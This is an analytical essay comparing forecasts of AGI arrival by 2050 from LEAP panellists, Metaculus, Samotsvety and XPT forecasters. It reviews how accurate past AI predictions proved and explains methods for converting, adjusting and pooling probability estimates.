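The four-point difference between superforecasters and experts is much smaller than this possible error, so it doesn't show that superforecasters now think AGI by 2050 is more likely than experts do.

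The experts' medians in LEAP combine forecasts from computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between these groups in the first three waves, which covered AI's progress and effects rather than the date of AGI. The result still counts against the idea that a panel's forecast depends mainly on how many people it recruits from each profession.

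### What "most panellists will agree" measures

LEAP often asks people to predict what the panel will say, which gives the institute answers it can score. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous critic titotal, shows how easily such answers can be misreported. Yarrow Bouchard first spotted the error, which concerned a question about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario. The survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description.

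An expert's forecast of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" can differ from her probability of rapid progress. If she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects roughly 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and roughly 20% if it doesn't, her best answer is about 35% under the panel's scoring rule, which penalises squared errors. It would be about 20% under a rule that penalised absolute errors. titotal doubts that many people did this calculation in the middle of a survey whose question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question.

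The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so forecasts of the scenario itself could not be scored. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a panellist who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what the other panellists will say. titotal accepts that some questions need to be scoreable, but would also ask directly for the probability of each scenario.

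The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the worst of this problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. Even so, the panel could be wrong. Let p be the chance that AGI exists by some date, r the chance that most panellists agree if it does, and f the chance that they agree if it doesn't. The chance of agreement is

a = pr + (1 − p)f, so p = (a − f)/(r − f)

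To illustrate a slightly gullible panel, titotal uses a 90% chance that it agrees AGI exists if it does (r) and a 20% chance that it agrees if it doesn't (f). With those values, a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 implies only a 29% chance of AGI. If the panel is instead slow to recognise AGI, with r = 80% and f = 5%, the same 40% implies a 47% chance. Slowness seems more likely than gullibility, since LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and somebody would have to check them. But some researchers already say that AGI exists under looser definitions, and panellists might vote on their own idea of AGI rather than the survey's.

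The Forecasting Research Institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so the panel could vote in 2050 only if somebody revived it. Forecasters probably answer as if the question were about AGI itself. If so, 40% is close to their real opinion, and the adjustments above are unnecessary.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone forecast, and its forecasters expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's panellists do. By 26 October 2026, about 1,900 forecasters had answered its question about the first "general AI" and about 1,800 had answered its question about the first "weakly general AI".

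| Question | Date of forecast | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| General AI | October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Weakly general AI | October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |

The forecast for general AI therefore implies a chance of more than 75% by 2050. Over twelve months, the median date became two and a half years earlier and the date by which the chance reaches 75% became almost nine years earlier, so forecasters now consider a long delay much less likely.

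Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says the median for general AI was 50 years away in 2020, but the dates moved later by two years in the year to February 2026, when the median was 2033. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that several well-known forecasters also moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, but that everyone it tracked who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The October values also predate METR's report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks that shift was in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting.

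Metaculus forecasters are predicting something narrower than the word AGI suggests. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that weakly general AI must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must do all the tasks and be able to explain how it works. Metaculus's stronger AGI question has four conditions, including general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours considers these conditions too strict because slow progress in robotics could delay the date on which they are met even if a system already does office work. It also considers them too loose because a system could meet all four and still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.

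Metaculus displayed a 25% chance of weakly general AI by September 2026 after that date had already passed. Either some forecasters think an existing system would qualify once someone tests it, or they haven't updated old forecasts. The platform's forecasts also imply that superintelligence will come before general AI. Forecasters expect the first superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from different questions don't have to add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, this order makes sense only if robots arrive late or the questions attract people with different views.

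80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus draws people who are unusually interested in AI. Their interest might make them better informed, or people who expect little from AI might never visit the question, and a large number of forecasters doesn't correct for that bias.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records, some of them superforecasters. In its most recent published forecast, from January 2023, the group gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The eight individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 44% to 75%.

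Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. To pass, the system must persuade at least half of the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the real people taking part. The group told its members to follow the spirit of the definition, because an AI could transform the economy and still be recognizable as an AI in conversation.

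This forecast and the close of the XPT were three months apart, but Samotsvety's 63% is about three times the superforecasters' 20.5%. Both groups have excellent records on short-range questions, so people with good records can evidently hold different views of AGI. The definitions differ, and Samotsvety's members had spent time with the newest systems and arguments about AI risk. They had also chosen to take part, and Samotsvety says that recruiting through social connections made the group lean somewhat towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

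In 2022 Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, but by January 2023 its forecasts had moved earlier, and the average of its members' median dates was 2041. The group attributes the change partly to relying more than before on imagining AI progress year by year and asking what might slow it, though some members still gave substantial weight to Laplace's rule and Davidson's semi-informative priors.

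### How outside forecasters reason

The XPT teams' summaries of their debates show that much of the disagreement was about method. One team explained that its members who forecast early dates were projecting the trend in recent AI models, while the others took a longer view and said that researchers had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. This was largely an argument between inside and outside views among forecasters with little connection to AI companies.

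Some forecasters gave low probabilities because of base rates. One argument for a 15% to 40% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was that predictions of the future are usually too optimistic. Others thought such a base rate couldn't outweigh recent progress in AI. At the other extreme, one argument for a 55% chance by 2030 and 100% by 2050 was that only a large catastrophe unrelated to AI was likely to prevent it. A forecast of 100% is unjustified on this question, since Bostrom might die or change his mind about what counts as AGI.

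Sceptics on the teams also doubted that bigger models would be enough for AGI. Some said it needed at least one new paradigm, and others pointed out that most human behaviour leaves no digital record for a model to learn from. One team observed that growth looks exponential until it starts to level off, so a smooth trend can't show how much longer it will continue. These are claims about how AI works, and several resemble arguments made by LeCun and Marcus.

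Forecasters paid close attention to the conditions of each question. The advanced AI question required one system to have four abilities, and one team warned that researchers might never bother with the video game Montezuma's Revenge once they had better things to work on. A late date can therefore reflect a badly chosen test rather than doubts about AI. Metaculus also includes the game among its conditions for weakly general AI.

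Forecasters also considered events outside AI research that could change when AGI arrives. XPT teams discussed wars, which might halt research or start an arms race, and laws against dangerous AI. Some allowed for human extinction. Two of Samotsvety's members put the chance of AGI ever arriving at no more than 80% to 90% because of possible catastrophes. Samotsvety's 31% forecast for AGI by 2030 also depended on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. It thought AGI by then would be about 20% more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan, which would raise the forecast to roughly 37%. Inside-view models that assume companies move as fast as technically feasible leave out such events.

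Outside forecasters also draw on other people's forecasts. XPT teams cited Cotra's biological anchors, Karnofsky's estimates, the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus, and one team argued for deferring to people who had thought about the subject for longer. Another team replied that AI enthusiasts had a record of extreme optimism. XPT forecasts are therefore not independent of Cotra's model. When a well-known modeller brings a date forward, some outside forecasters will move theirs forward too, without having learned anything new about AI themselves.

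### The gap between experts and superforecasters

It is safer to compare the two groups on the same question at the same time than to compare forecasts from 2022 and 2026. The 20.5% in 2022 is about Bostrom's opinion and the 44% in 2026 is about a panel's agreement on a detailed definition, so the difference between them does not measure a change in view. LEAP's experts are also different people from the dozen or so who answered in 2022, so the fall from 45.5% to 40% does not show that experts have become more sceptical.

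| Question | Date | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 2022 | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Median year for advanced AI | 2022 | 2046 | 2060 |
| Cheap AI can replace human labour, or has an equal effect, by 2070 | 2022–23 | 25% | 13% |
| AI's expected impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| AI's expected impact by 2040, on the same scale | 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
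| Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2026 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year for that agreement, if it comes | 2026 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |

In 2022 superforecasters were clearly more sceptical than the experts on all three questions. In 2026 they were as sceptical as the experts about AGI or slightly less so, and their forecast for METR's software tasks was two years earlier than the experts'.

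The rows on AI's impact are the best evidence that opinions changed, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered that question in both years. It uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the superforecasters' answers rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20, which narrowed the experts' lead from 0.36 to 0.17. Most individuals changed little, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier answer.

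Other LEAP results are consistent with this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups made similar forecasts on most questions in the fourth wave, although they gave very different written reasons. In the ninth wave, superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). These forecasts are weaker evidence about AGI, since an AI system well short of AGI could cause such an event, for example by mismanaging a power grid.

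The old gap between superforecasters and experts on the date of AGI has therefore closed, but there is little evidence that it has reversed. A three-year difference in medians is small when the middle half of the experts' distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters also had further to move, because they had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

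## How accurate the forecasts have been so far

For most of the history of AI, forecasters expected too much too soon. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to what AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Since 2022 most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve, but they have not underestimated AI's effect on the economy as a whole.

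Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but researchers can check old predictions whose dates have passed, and recent forecasts of benchmarks, company revenue and economic effects.

### The long record of early optimism

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a predictor dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

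The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common answer, like Simon's, was about twenty years, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

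Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, and some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession:

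| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but they suggest that the early dates for AGI came mostly from people who had chosen to work on it or to write about the future. Computer scientists in general may have been more cautious, though their survey answers are harder to remember than bold predictions like Simon's. Donald Michie surveyed them in the early 1970s, and his results suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

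A list of failed predictions also exaggerates how rash predictors were. A prediction from 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it said AI would arrive in less than 22 years, so failed predictions would tend to be short-range even if long-range predictions had been just as common.

The median forecast in the latest AI Impacts survey puts AI 18 years from the survey date. That is 27 years less than the wait forecast in the 2016 survey, though only eight years passed between the two. The latest figure falls within the range Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular, but the drop counts against the claim, still made by some people, that AI is always twenty years away. If researchers had been repeating a comfortable number, the wait would have stayed the same.

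Armstrong and Sotala had expected AI predictions to be poor, because experts judge well mainly when they soon find out whether they were right. Early AI forecasters almost never found out. Forecasting tournaments now provide some feedback, at least on short-term questions.

### The 2022 tournament

Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 have reached their resolution dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, which include four measures of AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

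| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four AI results, though they too thought each result less likely than not. Superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, experts by more. The experts expected faster change in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect general optimism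 about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individuals, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

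### Capability and economic effect in 2025 and 2026

More forecasts came due in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, which explains AI trends to the public. Of the 421 respondents, half expected HLMI by 2030, and most came through the Digest's newsletter and social media posts. LEAP's panellists, a more varied group, made forecasts for 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, Todd compared many of these forecasts with the outcomes. He had joined the panel in August 2025, so he was scoring his own forecasts too and was not a neutral judge.

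| Question | Median or typical forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest) | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human expert), end of 2025 | 1.1 (AI Digest) | 1.13, on five of the seven problems |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest) | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (AI Digest) | 72.6% |
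| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest) | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| **Economic effect** | | |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (LEAP superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
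| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (LEAP) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

LEAP's forecasters generally underestimated AI capabilities, while the AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, according to both Todd and Epoch AI. Todd puts the score at 94% by September 2026, a level he had not expected until about 2030.

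Todd reports a score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both scores are higher than the 14% the experts had forecast, and 33% is what they had expected for the end of 2030. However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so the two scores correspond to eight and five problems solved, and the experts' forecast to about two. If a model's true success rate were one in three, chance would typically shift its score on 15 problems by about 12 percentage points.

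Todd says that in April AI reached the three-hour time horizon most panellists expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the result appeared on METR's chart on 8 May, at 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours, but not the experts' 3.4 hours or the superforecasters' 3.5. Both groups' forecasts will be too low if the horizon grows even slightly before the end of the year.

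The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey began in April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by December, which implied a doubling about every seven months, the same rate as METR's original trend. If the 80% horizon instead grew tenfold a year, as METR has measured for 50% horizons since 2024, it would reach about 7.5 hours by December. Todd forecast 6 hours. He thinks his earlier forecasts were too low largely because he placed them halfway between the old trend and the new one.

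Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. LEAP's experts put the chance of AI solving one, or helping substantially, by 2030 at 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd says this could take several years. If the proof holds, the milestone came about 28 years earlier than the survey's median forecast. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

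Other AI Impacts milestones were also reached earlier than forecast. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do so several years earlier.

### AI 2027 and the company leaders

The *AI 2027* scenario has been more accurate than most forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, estimates that actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion.

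The forecasters preferred to give each category the same weight, which produces an average of 65%. Counting every prediction equally raises it to 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. They also found that time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.

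By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise came from a change of method, since the project dropped old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and it greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated this concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

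Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, gives a slightly longer test. He wrote it in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. That judgement isn't independent, because Scott Alexander, who made it, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The scenario is also a selected example, because Kokotajlo became well known partly because it held up, and people have mostly forgotten the 2021 scenarios that didn't.

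Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a more mixed record. A scorecard on the EA Forum for his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* marks him wrong for predicting that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models are only three to six months behind. It lists his forecast of AGI by 2027 as undecided.

Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too early. He thinks anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September it was not doing so across the software industry. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. That deadline has also passed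 without such AI arriving, at least by any definition as demanding as LEAP's.

Nobody has scored the leaders on a fixed list of questions, so Todd's rule is only a rough guide. It is also based on short-range claims. If it did apply to longer ones, Demis Hassabis's 2025 forecast of even odds of AGI by 2030 would become even odds by some date between 2030 and 2040.

### Why the economy looks unaffected

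AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected. AI Digest respondents commonly assumed that it would double or triple in a year from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at $6.4 billion, but tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the leading company would be earning at a yearly rate of only $55 billion by the end of 2026, whereas Anthropic was at about $65 billion by September, according to Todd.

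Yet $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of American output. AI can raise output by more than its users pay for it, but the gains are probably small across the economy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, with smaller gains on tasks that need deeper reasoning. If AI raised output by 15% to 26% on the 5.7% of work tasks where people use it, total output would rise by about 0.9% to 1.5%. Spread over several years, a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in output.

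Cautious forecasts of GDP and employment therefore did well, but their success doesn't favour sceptics over people who expected AGI soon, because both groups mostly made the same forecasts. Todd, for example, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but also wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

Forecasts of adoption have a more mixed record. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to gain widespread use in 2025, but use of AI at work was higher than most LEAP forecasters had predicted. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that AI is becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI largely agrees, but says revenue may be an exception.

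### What a few years of accuracy says about 2050

It is easy to read too much into a record as short as the XPT's four AI questions. The experts gave the actual results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, but all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single test, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the questions were independent.

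Statisticians estimate how many independent tests a set of n questions is worth with the formula

n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors. If ρ is 0.7, four questions are worth 1.3 independent ones. A hundred questions would still be worth only 1.4. More benchmarks from the same years therefore add little, and a different period of AI progress would be far more informative.

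In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%. A reader who trusted both groups equally would have averaged these to 33%. Odds of 3 to 1 in the experts' favour raise that to 39%, and odds of 65 to 1 raise it to 45%. Both increases assume that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over fully to forecasting AGI.

Accuracy at forecasting benchmarks seems to be little help in judging whose AGI timeline is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Two people can also agree on every benchmark forecast and still disagree about AGI. According to Epoch AI, this is an important part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize,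 who thinks it is decades away and puts less weight on benchmarks as a measure of progress towards it. A near-perfect forecast of RE-Bench, whose problems are much neater than real AI research, is weak evidence about which of them is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' short-run accuracy in the XPT had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The comparison didn't cover AGI dates, so it is weak evidence about them. The main groups of participants were also so similar in accuracy that a real link would have been hard to detect.

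Forecasters who have underestimated AI progress may now overcorrect. Suppose that in 2024 someone expected AGI in 2050, and progress then ran at twice the expected speed for two years. By 2026, four of the expected 26 years of progress would be done, leaving 22. If progress returned to its expected speed, AGI would arrive in 2048. If it stayed twice as fast, AGI would arrive in 2037. The two fast years alone bring the date forward by two years, and the other eleven depend on whether the speed lasts. The XPT offers some reason to expect it to last, since extending the current trend beat most individual forecasters. But that result covers only about three years, and the resolved questions included many slow-moving quantities for which any trend was likely to persist.

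The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, as progress fell behind *AI 2027*, then moved them earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and twice more by November. Each change may have been a sensible response to the evidence. But someone who had adopted the forecast in early 2026 would have had to revise it three times in a year, which is a reason to treat any single update as provisional.

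The next large batch of XPT questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought AGI by 2030 unlikely.

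## Combining the estimates into one probability for 2050

Forecasts of the probability of AGI by 2050 range from about 6% to more than 90%. Getting a single probability from them means putting them into a common form, choosing a rule for combining them and deciding how much weight to give each. The calculations are short, but every step involves judgement.

### Putting forecasts into a common form

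Some conversions need only multiplication, like the one that turned LEAP's conditional median of 2050 into a 40% chance, but others require fitting a curve. For its 2023 review of timelines, Epoch AI fitted gamma curves to forecasts that gave no figure for 2050. Holden Karnofsky had given transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, and the curve through those two points gives 44% by 2050. The same curve gives 24% by 2030, although Karnofsky had said only that the chance by 2036 was more than 10%. A curve is fairly reliable within ten years of a date the forecaster gave, but thirty years away it mostly reflects the shape the analyst chose.

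No formula converts an estimate for one definition of AGI into an estimate for another, but a forecaster can check whether the estimates are consistent. A machine that met AI Impacts' definition of HLMI would probably meet LEAP's definition of AGI once it was on sale, because LEAP leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. LEAP's AGI should therefore be at least about as likely as HLMI by 2050. Yet the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey give HLMI roughly 54% to 65%, while LEAP's experts give AGI 40%. The definitions can't explain why LEAP's figure is lower, so the gap must come from who was surveyed or how they were asked.

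The forecasts also differ in whether they allow for slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI development continues at full speed. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the project's documents before August had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and some had assumed there would be none. LEAP, Metaculus and Samotsvety ask whether AGI will actually arrive, so their forecasters should already have allowed for wars and new laws. Lowering their forecasts for these risks would count the risks twice.

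### Allowing for a slowdown

A forecast that assumes full speed needs an adjustment, and its size depends on how long a slowdown would last. If F(t) is the model's probability of AGI by year t, and a slowdown costs d years of progress, the model's figure for 2050 becomes its figure for d years earlier:

P(by 2050) = sum over d of P(delay of d years) × F(2050 − d)

Suppose a model puts the probability of AGI at 55% by 2030, 88% by 2040, 93% by 2045 and 95% by 2050. These figures and the chances of delay below are invented.

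| What happens | Chance | Years lost | Model's figure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious slowdown | 60% | 0 | 95% | 57.0% |
| War or a supply shock cuts off advanced chips | 20% | 5 | 93% | 18.6% |
| Regulation holds development back | 12% | 10 | 88% | 10.6% |
| A strict international ban lasts a generation | 8% | 20 | 55% | 4.4% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **91%** |

A 40% chance of serious delay lowers the forecast by only four points, because AGI arrives so early in this model that most delays would still end in time for it to arrive by 2050. If every delay lasted past 2050, the forecast would be 57%. The formula slightly overstates the reduction, since AGI might arrive before the slowdown begins and some research would continue during it.

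Much larger deductions are possible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance of avoiding each of five kinds of derailment: regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%). The chance of avoiding all five is 38%, which would cut the model's 95% to 36%. They expect the risks of regulation and war to rise as AGI gets closer, because workers would fear losing their jobs and rival states would fear losing power. That argument also applies to 2050. But they count any delay past 2043 as derailment, so 36% is too low for 2050.

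"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies ten conditional probabilities to reach 0.4%. It requires AI, including robots, that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. Five of the ten probabilities cover derailments such as war, but without them the result would still be only 1.1%, so most of the pessimism is technical. The paper acknowledges that a framework like this "is almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%, so slightly too much caution at every step greatly lowers the product.

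### Averaging probabilities or odds

Once the forecasts are comparable, the simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities. For forecasts of 6%, 40% and 99%, the average is 48%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the cube root and convert back:

(0.064 × 0.667 × 99)^(1/3) ≈ 1.61, and 1.61/2.61 ≈ 62%

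The two rules differ here almost entirely because of the 99%.

| Forecasts | Average probability | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, 40%, 95% | 47% | 48% |
| 6%, 40%, 99% | 48% | 62% |
| 6%, 40%, 99.9% | 49% | 78% |

Few people could explain why they were 99.9% sure of something in 2050 rather than 99%, but under the second rule that difference changes the combined probability by 16 percentage points. A single forecast of 100% would make the combined probability 100%, regardless of the other forecasts.

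Averaging the probabilities is right when exactly one forecast rests on true assumptions and nobody knows which. If three models contradict one another and each has a one-third chance of being correct, the laws of probability require the plain average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule with an example of two experts who give an event probabilities of 10% and 1%. Someone who can't tell which expert to trust would get 5.5% by averaging the probabilities, but 3.2% by averaging the log odds.

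The geometric mean suits forecasts in which each person has already weighed everything they know. Its advantage is that new evidence has the same effect whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling. If everyone learns something that doubles the odds of AGI, the pooled forecast rises from 62% to 76% in either order. With plain averaging, updating the three forecasts first gives 56%, while averaging them first gives 65%.

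Neither rule accounts for whether forecasts share evidence. Suppose one forecaster uses base rates and says 20%, while three others extrapolate the same trend and each say 90%. An equal average of the four is 72.5%, but counting the three extrapolations as one forecast lowers it to 55%. A fourth 90% forecast based on the same trend would raise the equal average without adding evidence about AGI.

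Dependence between estimates is harder to spot in real cases. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue "independently" gave almost the same date for an automated coder, and he became slightly more confident. The three methods use different inputs, but he chose the uncertain settings for all of them, and each method feeds into the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early. The forecasters tried not to look at results before choosing settings, but admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence, but much weaker than agreement between three separate teams with separate models.

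### Base rates as the prior, models as the evidence

Instead of averaging a base rate with a model of AI progress, a forecaster can start from the base rate and update it. Davidson's central yearly estimate gives odds of 24 to 370, or about 6%. Now suppose the progress seen so far, including AI that completes hours of programming and speeds up its own developers, is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't:

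24/370 × 10 ≈ 0.65, and 0.65/1.65 ≈ 39%

A ratio of 3 would give 16%, and a ratio of 50 would give 76%. Nobody can measure the ratio. It depends on how plausible one finds a world in which AI becomes excellent at programming and then stalls for decades. The more plausible that seems, the weaker today's progress is as evidence for AGI by 2050.

Double counting distorts the result even more here than in an average. If three trend extrapolations are treated as separate evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, they multiply the odds by 64 and give a probability of 81%. If all three rest on the same trend, the odds should be multiplied by only about 4, which gives about 21%.

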